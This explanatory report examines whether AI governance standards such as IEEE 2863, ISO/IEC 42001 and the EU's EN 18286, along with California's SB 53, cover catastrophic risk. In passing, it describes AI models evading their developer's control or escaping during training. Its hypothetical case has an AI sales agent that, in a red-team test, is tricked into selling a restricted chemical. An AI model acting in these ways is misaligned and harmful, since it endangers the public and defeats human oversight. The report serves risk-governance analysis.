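# Scope of organisational AI governance standards and whether they cover catastrophic risk

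## What these standards are and what counts as catastrophic

An organisational AI governance standard is a published document that tells a company or public body how to direct, manage and check its own development or use of artificial intelligence. It differs from a technical specification, which fixes the properties of a single product. The main examples are these:

- IEEE 2863-2026, a recommended practice from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association of engineers.
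- ISO/IEC 42001, a management system standard. It sets requirements for an organisation's policies, roles, processes and reviews, and an outside body can certify the organisation against it.
- The AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US agency that issues voluntary frameworks.

Any organisation that develops or uses AI can adopt these documents, so a bank with a credit-scoring model and a laboratory training the largest language models may use the same text. It is hard to tell from a title or an abstract whether that text covers the possibility of mass death. That depends on how binding the wording is, which part of the organisation has to act, and what the reader means by "catastrophic".

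ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) lists four international standards bodies: ITU itself (the UN's telecommunications agency, with 194 member states), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and IEEE. ISO and IEC write their AI standards in a joint committee with 48 participating members, so these standards carry both names. In Europe, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have run a joint AI committee since 2021, with more than 300 experts from over 20 countries.

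*Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) found that ISO's AI work at the time focused mainly on market efficiency and IEEE's on ethical concerns. The leading AI laboratories that worried about the risks of advanced AI were mostly absent from both. This evidence is seven years old and doesn't prove anything about the current texts, but it is a reason not to assume that their drafters had catastrophic risk in mind.

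### Board, management and testing

Governance, in the strict sense, is the work of the governing body, which is the board or equivalent group that answers for the whole organisation. The board sets direction, decides how much risk the organisation will accept, and holds the executives to account. The executives manage within those limits by writing policies, assigning people, commissioning assessments and dealing with the results. Technical testing sits below both, where engineers measure what a particular system does.

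Suppose a developer wants to test whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Designing and running the test is technical work. Management means making sure that the test happens before release and that the result reaches someone with authority. Governance means deciding in advance what result would stop the release and giving someone the power to stop it.

A document for boards may not need to include a test for biological capabilities, since such a test belongs elsewhere, but it has a gap if it doesn't cover what happens when the test gives a worrying result.

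### Shall, should and may

People use "standard" loosely for all of these documents, but the IEEE Standards Association's *Standards Board Operations Manual* reserves the word, in its narrow sense, for documents with mandatory requirements. A recommended practice presents procedures and positions that IEEE prefers, and a guide offers alternative approaches without clearly recommending one.

The difference is in the verbs. The same *Standards Board Operations Manual* defines four of them, and the table uses each in an invented sentence.

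| Verb | Meaning | Invented example | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| shall | requirement | "The organisation shall assess risks of mass death." | An organisation that skips the assessment cannot claim to conform. |
| should | recommendation | "The organisation should assess risks of mass death." | It can skip the assessment and still conform. |
| may | permission | "The organisation may assess risks of mass death." | It is free to do so. |
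| can | possibility | "AI systems can cause mass death." | A statement of fact, with no instruction attached. |

ISO's guidance for drafters gives "shall", "should" and "may" the same roles. KANBrief (2015), a German newsletter on standards and workplace safety, sets out matching definitions from the joint ISO/IEC rules and those of CEN and CENELEC. It argues for keeping "should" out of standards altogether, because users need to know exactly what they must do to comply. On that view, a recommendation is a weak way to address anything important. The counter-argument is that experts may agree on advice when they could not agree on an obligation.

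IEEE 2863 is a recommended practice, and its wording is weak even for a recommended practice. According to the abstract of IEEE SA's *IEEE Approved Draft Recommended Practice for Organizational Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it offers principles that the governing body "should consider and prioritize" and processes that it "should consider". A board could fully follow the recommendation on processes by considering one, rejecting it and recording its reasons.

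Whether a sentence in a standard sets a requirement depends as much on where it appears as on its verb. IEEE separates normative material, which defines conformance or is needed to implement the document, from informative material, which is included only for information. Front matter and ordinary notes are informative. Notes to tables are also informative, but footnotes to tables are normative. A warning about human extinction in an introduction therefore creates no duty, so finding the word "catastrophic" in a standard does little to show that the standard requires anything about catastrophic risk.

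### How a voluntary text gains force

None of the bodies that publish these documents can fine a company for ignoring them. Cihon argues that other institutions enforce them through markets, procurement rules, national mandates and treaties.

Contracts are the simplest way to make a standard binding. A hospital buying diagnostic software can make conformity with a named standard a condition of the purchase, and the supplier is then legally obliged to conform. The parties have to create this obligation themselves, because IEEE bars contractual terms such as guarantees and indemnities from its own documents. Certification encourages conformity by affecting an organisation's reputation and access to customers. An independent auditor checks the organisation against the standard's requirements, which are the sentences that use "shall", and issues or withholds a certificate. A company can therefore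 be certified without the auditor examining a risk that appears only in a recommendation.

A company can ignore the recommendations in an informative annex and still comply with the standard. However, KANBrief warns that a judge or contract partner might decide that the company knew of those recommendations and had to follow them. KANBrief cites no case, so this is only a caution about legal risk.

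Legislation can do the most to give standards force. Under the EU AI Act, a company that follows the relevant European standard can gain a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) instead requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework, describe in it how they approach incorporating national and international standards, and comply with the framework. A developer that commits to ISO/IEC 42001 in its framework may therefore break state law if it drops the standard. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) puts the maximum civil penalty at $1 million per violation.

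Cihon judged market forces too weak to spread standards for fundamental research and other work far removed from a sale. This matters for catastrophic risk because a customer can insist on terms for the product it buys, but has little say over a model that is still being trained or that the developer runs only for its own staff. If the worst risks arise from those activities, contracts will do little about them, and a standard's influence there will depend mostly on legislation or the developer's own conviction.

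### Three definitions of catastrophe

SB 53 contains a legal definition. The enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in an online archive of AI policy documents, treats as catastrophic a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes:

- more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or
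- property losses above $1 billion.

The threshold is more than 50 casualties, so 51 serious injuries would qualify even if nobody died. The California Assembly's analysis of the final bill gives the same figure, but its analysis of an earlier version gives more than 100. The threshold is therefore a legislative choice rather than a scientific finding about where catastrophe begins.

Besides meeting the numerical threshold, the harm must arise from a single incident, and the model must have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; engaged, without meaningful human oversight, in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user. A "frontier model" is one whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The definition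 excludes risks from information publicly available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model (the law's term for a general-purpose model of any size), risks from lawful federal activity, and harm from a combination of software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

The definition would therefore exclude 500 deaths that a smaller model helped to cause, or 500 deaths caused one at a time by a frontier model's bad medical advice. Damage to wildlife or an ecosystem counts only to the extent that it also injures people or destroys property.

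California's wording has influence beyond the state. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, reports that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

Researchers who study threats to civilisation define catastrophe on another scale. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), written for the UN's disaster-reduction office and the International Science Council, reviews the competing definitions. The most widely used one, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, sets the threshold for a global catastrophe at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in economic loss. Later authors proposed the loss of 10 per cent of the world's population, or of 25 per cent together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food. Sundaram and Mani call the 10 million and $10 trillion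 figures arbitrary and use 10 per cent of the population as a working threshold, though their definition also includes events that change humanity's future trajectory.

The proposed global thresholds differ widely. With about 8.2 billion people alive, 10 per cent means some 820 million deaths. Covid-19 falls far short of that, with about 7 million recorded deaths, though upper estimates of 20 million would put it over the 10 million threshold. The 1918 influenza was also below 10 per cent, killing at most about 5.4 per cent of humanity. The lowest global threshold, 10 million deaths, is still roughly 200,000 times California's.

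Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk covers outcomes that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The philosopher Toby Ord writes of threats to humanity's long-term potential. Sundaram and Mani prefer to define it as extinction or the irreversible collapse of society worldwide. None of these definitions includes a casualty threshold. One of Bostrom's categories, "crunches", consists of futures in which human life continues but its further development is permanently blocked.

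These differences affect whether a document counts as covering catastrophic risk. One unclear case would be a standard whose severity scale ends at "multiple deaths" and that requires every risk at that level to go to the board.

The standard mostly covers catastrophic risk under California's definition. An AI-run cyberattack that could kill 60 people would get the top rating and be reported to the board, although a billion dollars of damage without casualties might be missed. Coverage is doubtful at best under the 10 per cent definition, because the scale gives 820 million deaths the same rating as three. The board would be warned but would have no sign that this risk was of a different order. The scale has no level for a "crunch" that kills nobody. A claim that a standard "covers catastrophic risk" therefore means little without a stated threshold.

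### Five coverage questions

The five questions below are this report's own way of comparing documents, and no standards body has issued or endorsed them. Each question is a separate test, so a document can do well on one and fail another.

1. **Is the activity within scope, including training and internal use?** Definitions need care here. In SB 53 "deploy" means making a model available to a third party, and the definition of catastrophic risk therefore lists development, storage and use as well. A standard for "deployed systems", if its drafters used the word in that sense, would leave out a model that its developer trains and runs only on its own premises.

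2. **Is the harm named, or only caught by general words?** "Harm to society" includes a pandemic as a matter of logic. But an assessor who works down a list of privacy, bias and security has no prompt to think of one, and an auditor has no particular entry to ask for. General words still count for something, since they let a person inside the organisation argue that the harm belongs in the assessment.

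3. **Can the severity scale register it?** If the top level begins at a few deaths or at a serious financial loss, everything worse receives the same score. Some scales measure only damage to the organisation itself, and on those a disaster for other people can rank below a fall in the share price.

4. **Does exceeding a limit oblige the organisation to act or stop?** The limits are its risk criteria, the reference levels against which it decides whether a risk is acceptable. A duty to set them is weaker than it looks if the organisation can choose any level it likes, or can cross the level and merely record the fact. The verb decides a good deal here, and so does the presence of an option to halt training or withhold a release.

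5. **Does anyone outside check?** A company's review of its own work is worth less than an independent one, above all when a bad result would delay a product. IEEE's rules leave room for this. On grounds of health, safety or environmental protection, an IEEE document can include a general requirement for independent assessment or testing, so long as it does not dictate which firm does the work. A working group that wanted outside checks for catastrophic risk could not fairly be told that the rulebook forbids them.

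## What IEEE 2863 asks of an organisation

IEEE 2863-2026 is a 77-page document on how organisations should govern their development or use of AI. It has three parts: principles for the governing body, processes for putting them into effect, and case studies that apply the processes to particular AI systems. IEEE (2026) lists it as a new recommended practice, approved on 4 June 2026. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, chairs the working group that wrote it.

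A reseller charges $102 for the full text of IEEE 2863. IEEE (2023) announced a programme that gives free access to selected standards on AI ethics and governance. IEEE 2863 falls within that subject and may be included, so readers may want to check there before paying.

This account is based on the free material, which consists of an abstract, the keywords for draft D2 of March 2026, and an earlier statement of the project's scope and purpose. Its descriptions of the content of principles and processes are therefore inferences from their names and from comparable documents. Twenty-seven keywords are far too few to index 77 pages, so a subject missing from the list may still have a chapter in the text.

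### Fifteen principles

The keywords from IEEE SA carry no labels to separate principles from processes, but their order makes the division fairly clear. Four general terms come first (artificial intelligence, governance, principles, processes), then fifteen qualities or values, then eight activities. The fifteen values also form three alphabetical runs, which suggests that the drafters sorted them into groups. The descriptions of the groups here are guesses:

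- People and society: human oversight, non-discrimination, privacy, social balance, stewardship and environmental sustainability, well-being.
- Whether the system works properly: competency, effectiveness, safety, security.
- Whether people can understand it, direct it and answer for it: accountability, controllability, explainability, transparency, trustworthiness.

"Safety" is listed next to competency and effectiveness, so it may mean mainly that a system works as intended and doesn't injure the people who use it. A chatbot that gave accurate, reliable help to someone planning a massacre could pass that test, and only the security principle might rule it out. A definition that covered harm to anyone would be much broader. For anyone with a copy of the standard, this definition is the first thing to check.

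Controllability applies most directly to an AI system that evades its operators, which California's SB 53 treats as one route to catastrophe. Most firms will probably read it as the more modest requirement that staff can correct the system or switch it off. Human oversight is listed separately, presumably because an off switch doesn't help if nobody is monitoring the system. "Social balance" is not a standard term in AI governance and could mean anything from fair access to the distribution of power. "Stewardship and environmental sustainability" at least requires the board to consider environmental damage, whatever else the text includes under that heading.

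The advice in the IEEE SA abstract to "prioritize" these principles could mean putting them ahead of other business aims, such as revenue, or ranking them against each other. The abstract's mention of tensions between principles fits the second reading well. The difference matters a lot for extreme harm because, under that reading, a board could rank effectiveness above safety among the fifteen principles and still follow the recommendation.

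### Eight processes

The remaining keywords name activities. This is what each would probably have an organisation do:

- **Life cycle oversight.** Follow each system from the first proposal through training or purchase, testing, release, later changes and retirement. At set points, a named person decides whether it goes ahead.
- **Auditing.** Have people who did not build the system compare its records and behaviour with the organisation's policies.
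- **Ethics oversight.** Give a committee or an officer the job of questioning proposed uses. A separate IEEE project concerns a standard for certifying that an organisation has operating procedures for this function at every stage of the life cycle, and it includes feedback from products already on the market.
- **Incident response.** Tell staff how to report a failure, contain it, investigate it and notify the people it affects.
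- **Value chain management.** Check the suppliers of models and data, and perhaps set conditions for customers. The IEEE standard on buying AI systems covers the purchasing side in detail, from defining the problem and evaluating vendors to negotiating the contract and monitoring it.
- **Stakeholder identification and engagement.** Work out whom the system affects and ask them about it.
- **Intellectual property assessment.** Check who holds rights in the training data and the outputs.
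- **Red teaming.** Have testers attack the system, or try to misuse it, before a real attacker does.

Several of these practices could lead an organisation to ask about mass death. Red teaming is the most natural place to ask, because testers have to imagine someone with bad intentions. Life cycle oversight matters at least as much, since it is where someone could act on the answer. Stakeholder engagement is a poor fit for the largest risks, because a company can consult the patients who will use a diagnostic tool but not everyone a pandemic could affect.

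The project's earlier statement of purpose, reproduced in AI Standards Hub's *Recommended Practice for Organizational Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, also covered how an organisation deals with government regulation, professional standards, recommendations from academics and non-governmental organisations, and public values. The current abstract does not mention this function, so it may not be in the approved text. If it is, people inside a company could use it to raise extreme harm, by arguing that the company's governance has to respond to a law such as SB 53 or to published advice on biological weapons.

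### Case studies and conflicts between principles

The case studies show how to use the processes in specific applications, including where two principles conflict. Transparency and security, for example, can conflict if a red team discovers a way to make a company's model explain how to produce a poison. Transparency is a reason to publish the result so that other developers can check their own models, while security is a reason to withhold it until the company has fixed the problem. Blocking every question about toxic chemistry would protect the public, but it would also make the model less effective, because it could no longer help a student or a hospital pharmacist with those questions.

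The way the case studies resolve such conflicts may affect extreme risks more than the list of principles does. One method would be to weigh the principles case by case and look for a reasonable compromise. A small chance of an enormous disaster can easily be outweighed, because the drawbacks of caution are certain and immediate. Another would be to rule out some outcomes regardless of commercial benefit. A single worked case of the second method would give a board a model for refusing to release a system.

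The public material does not show which applications the drafters chose. IEEE's general *AI Ethics and Governance* guide for organisations opens with facial recognition that misidentified people, a chatbot that went rogue and a lawyer sanctioned over invented citations. The guide presents these everyday failures as expensive lessons for the organisations involved. It is a separate document from 2863, so it is only weak evidence about the cases in the standard.

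### The five coverage questions

In the table, "established" means the abstract or keywords settle the point, "inferred" means they make it likely, and "unknown" means only the full text can settle it.

| Coverage question | Point at issue | Answer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developers and users of AI | Both in scope | Established |
| Scope | Training runs and models for internal use only | Probably in scope | Inferred |
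| Naming | Extreme harm under general words such as safety and security | Probably included | Inferred |
| Naming | Mass death or extinction by name | No evidence either way | Unknown |
| Severity | A scale that separates a disaster from an ordinary accident | No evidence either way | Unknown |
| Action | A duty on the board to adopt the processes | None: the board "should consider" them | Established |
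| Action | A recommended point at which to halt training or release | No evidence either way | Unknown |
| Outside checking | Some form of auditing | Included | Established |
| Outside checking | An auditor from outside the organisation | No evidence either way | Unknown |

The scope of IEEE 2863 looks fairly good. Its abstract covers "development or use" of AI within an organisation's operations, which in ordinary English includes training a model and running it in-house, though a narrow definition elsewhere in the standard could still exclude these activities. The phrase "within its operations" also makes it somewhat unclear whether the standard covers harm that a model causes after a customer has taken it away, although the reference to value chain management suggests that the drafters considered customers as well as suppliers.

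Neither the abstract nor the keywords of IEEE 2863 contain the word "risk", and the only assessment listed in the keywords is for intellectual property. The full text could still cover risk assessment, either as part of life cycle oversight or under the safety principle, but the public description gives no evidence of a severity scale or risk criteria.

Our conclusion about what action IEEE 2863 asks for is based on the verbs used to describe it, and the full text could be much better than those verbs suggest. For example, it might recommend that a board decide in advance which test results would stop a release.

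### Pressure from courts, regulators and insurers

In the ASU News interview *Exploring the intersection of law and technology* (2024), Marchant classes private standards as soft law, meaning expectations that a government cannot directly enforce. The Federation of American Scientists makes a similar point about the voluntary risk assessment framework under US Executive Order 14409. Officially, only concern for reputation and public scrutiny can push a company to follow that framework.

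Marchant nevertheless thinks that a document like 2863 can acquire legal force. He discussed the project, then still in draft, in a podcast interview, Carnegie Council's *Approches non contraignantes de la gouvernance de l'IA* (2021), and argued that US courts can sometimes enforce such a standard as a standard of care. An injured person would sue for negligence and cite the published practice as evidence of what a reasonably careful company would have done.

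That argument is harder to make with 2863, because a board can follow its wording and still reject a process, and because the standard is new. *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (Marchant, Carnegie Council, 2021) describes courts holding companies to principles that have become well established in an industry. IEEE 2863 was approved in June 2026 and has had little chance to become established anywhere.

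Marchant told the Carnegie Council that if a company publicly commits to a voluntary programme and then ignores it, the US Federal Trade Commission can treat this as a deceptive business practice. A company that never mentions 2863 does not run this risk. He also said that nanotechnology regulators needed years to settle definitions and test methods, while insurers could impose conditions at once, which changed how companies handled the materials. Some companies that feared misuse of their products enforced voluntary rules through their supply chains, and he suggested that AI developers could do the same with their users.

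Negligence claims, insurance and supply-chain pressure all work better for ordinary harm than for catastrophe. A negligence claim comes after the injury, and no company could pay compensation for ten million deaths. An insurer can act beforehand, but it has a financial interest only in the losses its policies cover. Supply-chain pressure is more promising because a developer can refuse to supply a customer before any harm occurs. But that depends on the developer caring about the risk, and it doesn't constrain the developer's own conduct.

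Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, a colleague at Arizona State, collected 634 soft-law programmes for AI dating from before 2020. Only 31 per cent publicly described any means of implementation or enforcement, though others may have had unpublished ones. IEEE 2863 is better than most by this modest measure, since it has named processes as well as principles. It also addresses the governing body, and Marchant says that programmes without support from the top of an organisation are much less effective.

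He is less optimistic about guidelines that cost companies money. In his essay for the Carnegie Council, he points out that guidelines work best when every company has an incentive to follow them, and that companies will sometimes have to give up profit to use AI responsibly, for example by declining to manipulate people with it. Holding back a finished model after a worrying test would also mean giving up profit, and the sums could be much larger.

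### An AI agent at a chemicals wholesaler

A hypothetical chemicals wholesaler wants an AI agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks as well as answering questions, to reply to customers, open accounts and book deliveries. The agent runs on a language model rented from a developer. Some of the wholesaler's products could help someone make a poison gas, so the extreme harm here is an attack that kills several hundred people with material the agent sold. That would exceed California's casualty threshold but fall far short of any global one. The board has adopted IEEE 2863 and decided to use four of its processes.

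Value chain management begins before the purchase, when the wholesaler asks the developer about reliability, data protection and who pays for mistakes. The wholesaler could also ask whether the developer has tested the model for help with chemical weapons, and whether a customer's instructions can override the model's refusals. Nothing in the public description of 2863 prompts those questions. The wholesaler might have to ask them if the developer's terms of use make it responsible for preventing dangerous sales.

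Red teaming follows once the agent runs in a test environment. Most testers will try to extract an undeserved discount or another customer's address. A tester who knows the chemicals trade might pose as a new company with false papers and order a restricted product. Whether anyone tries this depends on who is on the team and what its instructions cover. If someone does, and the agent opens the account and books the delivery, the wholesaler has clear evidence of a serious danger, but it still needs someone with the authority to act on it.

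That should happen under life cycle oversight, when a manager decides whether to launch. If the board has ruled that a person must approve every sale of a restricted product, the manager has to delay the launch until the agent complies. If the board has set no such limit, the manager must weigh safety and human oversight against the savings from the agent, and may decide to launch and fix the problem later. Nothing in the abstract would prevent that, but the law on dangerous chemicals might, because a sale can be illegal whether a clerk or an agent makes it. The wholesaler's insurer might also refuse cover. The same question should come up again whenever the wholesaler gives the agent new powers, such as approving larger orders.

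Incident response applies after the launch. Suppose a warehouse worker notices four new customers with different names and the same delivery address. Nobody has been hurt and every invoice has been paid. A procedure that grades incidents by actual loss would rank this lowest, and the accounts department would probably close it as a duplicate record. One that grades them by potential harm would send it to the board the same day, and probably to the police. Both procedures count as incident response, so the keyword doesn't show which one 2863 recommends. Without the second procedure, the outcome depends on a legal duty to report suspicious sales, where one exists, or on a worker who keeps asking about the address.

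## What ISO/IEC 42001 and its companion standards require, and what a certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001 states its requirements with "shall", so an organisation can fail to conform to it, which is hardly possible with IEEE 2863. ISO/IEC (2023) published the standard in December 2023. The 51-page text has seven clauses of requirements, numbered 4 to 10, and four annexes. Annex A lists controls (measures that change a risk), and Annex B explains how to put them in place. Annex C lists possible objectives and sources of risk, and Annex D covers use in particular sectors.

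The standard sets no limit on what an AI system may do. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, compares it with the NIST framework and the EU AI Act and concludes that it leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contract or law. The organisation therefore largely decides whether its management system covers mass death.

As an example of how those choices work, a hypothetical developer has trained a language model that is unusually good at biology. Its main product, an assistant built on that model, helps hospital laboratories write up test results. The extreme harm is that someone uses the model to help create a pathogen that kills more than 10 million people, enough to pass the lowest of the global thresholds.

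### Context, scope and leadership

Clause 4 requires the developer to first determine which issues affect its management system, what its AI systems are for, and what role it plays, such as producer, provider or customer. It must also determine whether climate change, the only worldwide problem the clause names, is a relevant issue. It then identifies its interested parties, which by definition include anyone a decision could affect, so the potential victims of a pandemic qualify. But the developer decides which parties are relevant and which of their requirements to address.

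Under clause 4.3, the organisation then "shall determine the boundaries and applicability" of its management system and document this scope. The developer could limit the scope to the hospital assistant and the team that runs it, which would exclude the training of the underlying model and any use of unreleased versions by its own researchers. It would have to consider the issues and requirements it had already identified, but the clause does not oblige it to include every AI activity.

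Two notes in the definitions make a narrow scope matter more. If the scope covers only part of a company, "organization" means that part, and "top management" means the people who run it. The head of the hospital product could therefore carry out every leadership duty in the standard without the company's board ever seeing a result.

Clause 5 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires top management to provide resources, assign responsibilities, build the standard's requirements into ordinary business processes and establish an AI policy. The policy must suit the organisation's purpose, give a framework for setting objectives, and commit the organisation to meeting applicable requirements and to continual improvement. The required commitments do not include avoiding serious harm. The standard also defines "governing body", but clause 5 gives that body no duties of its own.

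### Risk assessment

ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", whether that effect is good or bad. This definition includes both human extinction and a missed sales target. The organisation must establish risk criteria, but it chooses where to set them. A note to this requirement makes it the organisation's role to adopt "a vision of risk adapted to its context".

Clause 6.1.2 then requires a repeatable process with these steps:

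1. Identify the risks that help or hinder the organisation's AI objectives.
2. Assess the consequences for the organisation, individuals and societies if a risk materialises.
3. Assess the "realistic likelihood" of each risk, where applicable.
4. Determine the level of each risk.
5. Compare the levels with the risk criteria and put the risks in order of priority for treatment.

The second step is useful for catastrophic risk because the organisation must consider harm to societies, so it would struggle to defend a scale that counted only its own financial losses.

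The first step, identification, is more of a problem because it starts from objectives that the organisation writes itself. Suppose the developer's objectives are accurate reports, fast responses and patient privacy. A terrorist's misuse of the model would cause immense harm without hindering any of these, so an assessor who followed the wording closely could leave it out. If the developer added the objective that its models should not contribute to serious public harm, the same misuse would belong at the top of the list of risks.

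The developer could also dismiss the danger through its risk criteria, by accepting every risk it rates as remote, whatever the consequences. A pandemic risk rated as remote would then need no treatment. An auditor can check that the criteria exist and that the developer applied them, but has little basis in Clause 6.1.1 for objecting that they are too lax, because the clause sets no minimum.

### Risk treatment and the Annex A controls

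After ranking its risks, the organisation decides how to treat them and which controls it needs. It must compare those controls with Annex A to check that it has not missed any necessary ones. Dhiman counts 38 controls in Annex A, grouped under nine objectives. They cover subjects such as the AI policy, roles, impact assessment, data, human oversight, security and suppliers.

Annex A is normative, but not all of its 38 controls are compulsory. An organisation can exclude a control if it justifies doing so, and one permitted justification is that the risk assessment did not find the control necessary. So if the developer's assessment missed the danger from pathogens, the developer can use that assessment to justify leaving out controls that would have reduced the danger.

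The organisation records these decisions in a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and the reasons for including or excluding them. Three invented entries show what the developer's statement might contain:

| Subject of the control | Decision | Recorded reason |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of effects on patients | Included | A wrong report could delay treatment |
| Checks on outside data suppliers | Excluded | The developer collects all the data itself |
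| Tests of whether the model helps with pathogens, as an extra control | No entry | None |

The last row matters here because the organisation must justify excluding an Annex A control, but it doesn't have to explain the absence of an extra control that nobody proposed. Someone reading the statement would see two sensible decisions and wouldn't notice the gap.

Organisations can also make the system much stronger by adding controls beyond those in Annex A. The standard describes the annex as non-exhaustive and requires the organisation to identify any further controls that its chosen treatment needs. A cautious developer could add biological testing before each release and specify a result that would stop the release. Auditors could then check whether the developer followed that rule.

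Finally, designated management approves the treatment plan and accepts the "residual AI risks", those that remain after treatment. Clause 6.1.3 sets no limit on the risk managers may accept. The developer could describe the danger from pathogens accurately, do little to reduce it, accept the rest and still conform.

Annex C might prompt an assessor to consider a wider range of risks, although it is guidance rather than a requirement. Dhiman gives two examples of the risk sources it lists: model drift (a change in a model's performance over time) and lack of explainability. Both help an assessor ask how a system might fail, but they are less useful for assessing deliberate misuse, where the model does exactly what its user wants.

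### Impact assessment

The impact assessment in clause 6.1.4 is the part of ISO/IEC 42001 most likely to lead an organisation to consider catastrophic harm. The organisation must define a process for assessing how developing, providing or using its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and societies. The assessment must determine the consequences of a system's deployment, its intended use and its "foreseeable misuse". The organisation must document the result and consider it in the risk assessment, so it can still identify a danger that the risk assessors missed.

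The standard's 26 definitions do not include "foreseeable". But a developer could hardly claim that the use of a model with strong biological abilities to make a weapon was unforeseeable, because California's SB 53 lists expert-level help with biological weapons as a route to catastrophe. If the model itself is within scope, leaving that misuse out of the assessment would probably breach clause 6.1.4.

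The clause still has gaps. Its description of the process mentions development, but its list of what the assessment must determine covers only deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse. A model that escaped its developer's control during training would fit the description better than the list. The developer could also argue that a terrorist could not misuse its hospital assistant in the relevant way because the assistant accepts only laboratory reports. Even if that is true of the assistant, it might be false of the underlying model, which the developer has left out of scope.

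Clause 6.1.4 requires an impact assessment and sets no threshold for potential impact, although Dhiman describes the assessment as a requirement for systems with a high potential impact on people or society. An organisation that used such a threshold to skip an assessment would risk nonconformity. The organisation "can" make the result available to interested parties where appropriate, but it does not have to, even if the result is alarming.

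A narrow scope is the safest option for a developer that wants to avoid addressing catastrophic risk, because the underlying model never comes up for assessment. The developer may also accept the residual risk, but this leaves a record of who approved it, which a court or regulator might later ask to see. Ignoring a well-known misuse of a system within scope is the hardest option to defend.

### Operation, internal audit and management review

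Clause 8 covers operation, and its headings repeat risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment. It requires the organisation to carry out the processes it defined under clause 6. Under this clause, a new version of the developer's model should lead someone to reopen the old assessment.

Clause 9 covers monitoring, internal audit and management review. An internal auditor gathers evidence and compares it with set criteria. Under the standard, the audit is internal whether the auditor is an employee or an outsider working on the organisation's behalf. In the management review, senior people consider how the whole management system is performing and what should change. A disturbing test result could reach them in this review, but if the scope is narrow, they might again be the heads of the hospital product.

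Clause 10 deals with nonconformity, which the standard defines as the "non-fulfilment of a requirement". Corrective action means removing the cause of a nonconformity so that it does not happen again. Neither definition mentions injury to people. If the hospital assistant helped a poisoner kill someone even though the developer had followed every procedure, the death would not in itself be a nonconformity. A sensible developer would still respond, and could do so under the heading of continual improvement.

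### What the companion standards add

Three companion standards cover parts of this process in more detail. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risk. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) says it provides techniques for identifying, analysing, evaluating and treating AI-specific risks, and that it aligns with ISO 31000, ISO's general risk management standard. The paper also labels it certifiable, which appears to be a mistake, since ISO/IEC 42001 refers to it only as guidance.

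ISO/IEC 42005 expands on the impact assessment. An organisation deciding how widely to search for effects on society would naturally consult it.

ISO/IEC 38507 is for governing bodies, so it partly fills the gap in clause 5 of ISO/IEC 42001, which addresses managers but not the board. The notes in ISO/IEC 42001 recommend 38507 for drafting an AI policy and, together with ISO/IEC 23894, for deciding how much risk to take and of what type. A board that wanted to rule out some outcomes would do so when deciding what risks to take.

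However, an organisation can be certified without reading any of the three companion standards. ISO/IEC 42001 has a single normative reference, to a standard on AI terminology, and mentions the companions only in notes, so any guidance they contain on extreme harm does not bind a certified organisation. They influence certification mainly through auditors, whose required knowledge includes 23894 and 42005 by name but not 38507. The document for boards, 38507, is therefore probably the least likely of the three to come up in an audit.

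### European standards for high-risk systems

A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 does not bring a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. Dhiman calls treating the certificate as proof of legal compliance a "category error with liability consequences". CEN and CENELEC are writing separate standards for that purpose, and two of them resemble parts of ISO/IEC 42001.

EN 18286 sets requirements for a quality management system, which covers how a provider organises its work so that its products meet the law. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026) dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026. The standard is mainly for organisations that put high-risk AI systems on the market or into service, according to the abstract in CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) gives the same audience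 for the British edition and adds that a provider in any industry can apply it.

An adopted standard creates the presumption of conformity only once the European Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) lists 14 October 2026 as the date on which EN 18286 becomes applicable, under Commission Implementing Decision 2026/2274. That date had not arrived in early October, so a provider should confirm the citation in the Official Journal before relying on the standard.

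The risk-management standard is further behind. CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026), numbered prEN 18228, went to the national members for enquiry in May 2026, and comments at that stage can still change the text. This standard matters more for extreme harm than the quality-management standard because it deals with which dangers a provider has to look for.

The AI Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and nothing in those aims excludes mass death. Its high-risk category is narrower, because a system mostly qualifies through its intended purpose, either as a safety component of a regulated product or in a listed field such as critical infrastructure, employment or law enforcement. An AI system that controls a city's water treatment could poison thousands of people, and it would probably fall under critical infrastructure. But a general-purpose model doesn't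 become high-risk merely because it can explain how to poison the same water.

The hypothetical developer's hospital assistant might count as high-risk under these rules if medical device law covered it, and the developer would then have to examine how a wrong report could injure a patient. Whether the developer also had to address the much larger danger from the underlying model would depend on the Act's separate obligations for general-purpose models with systemic risk.

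The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to Dhiman, one stated reason was the slow arrival of the standards.

### What an auditor checks

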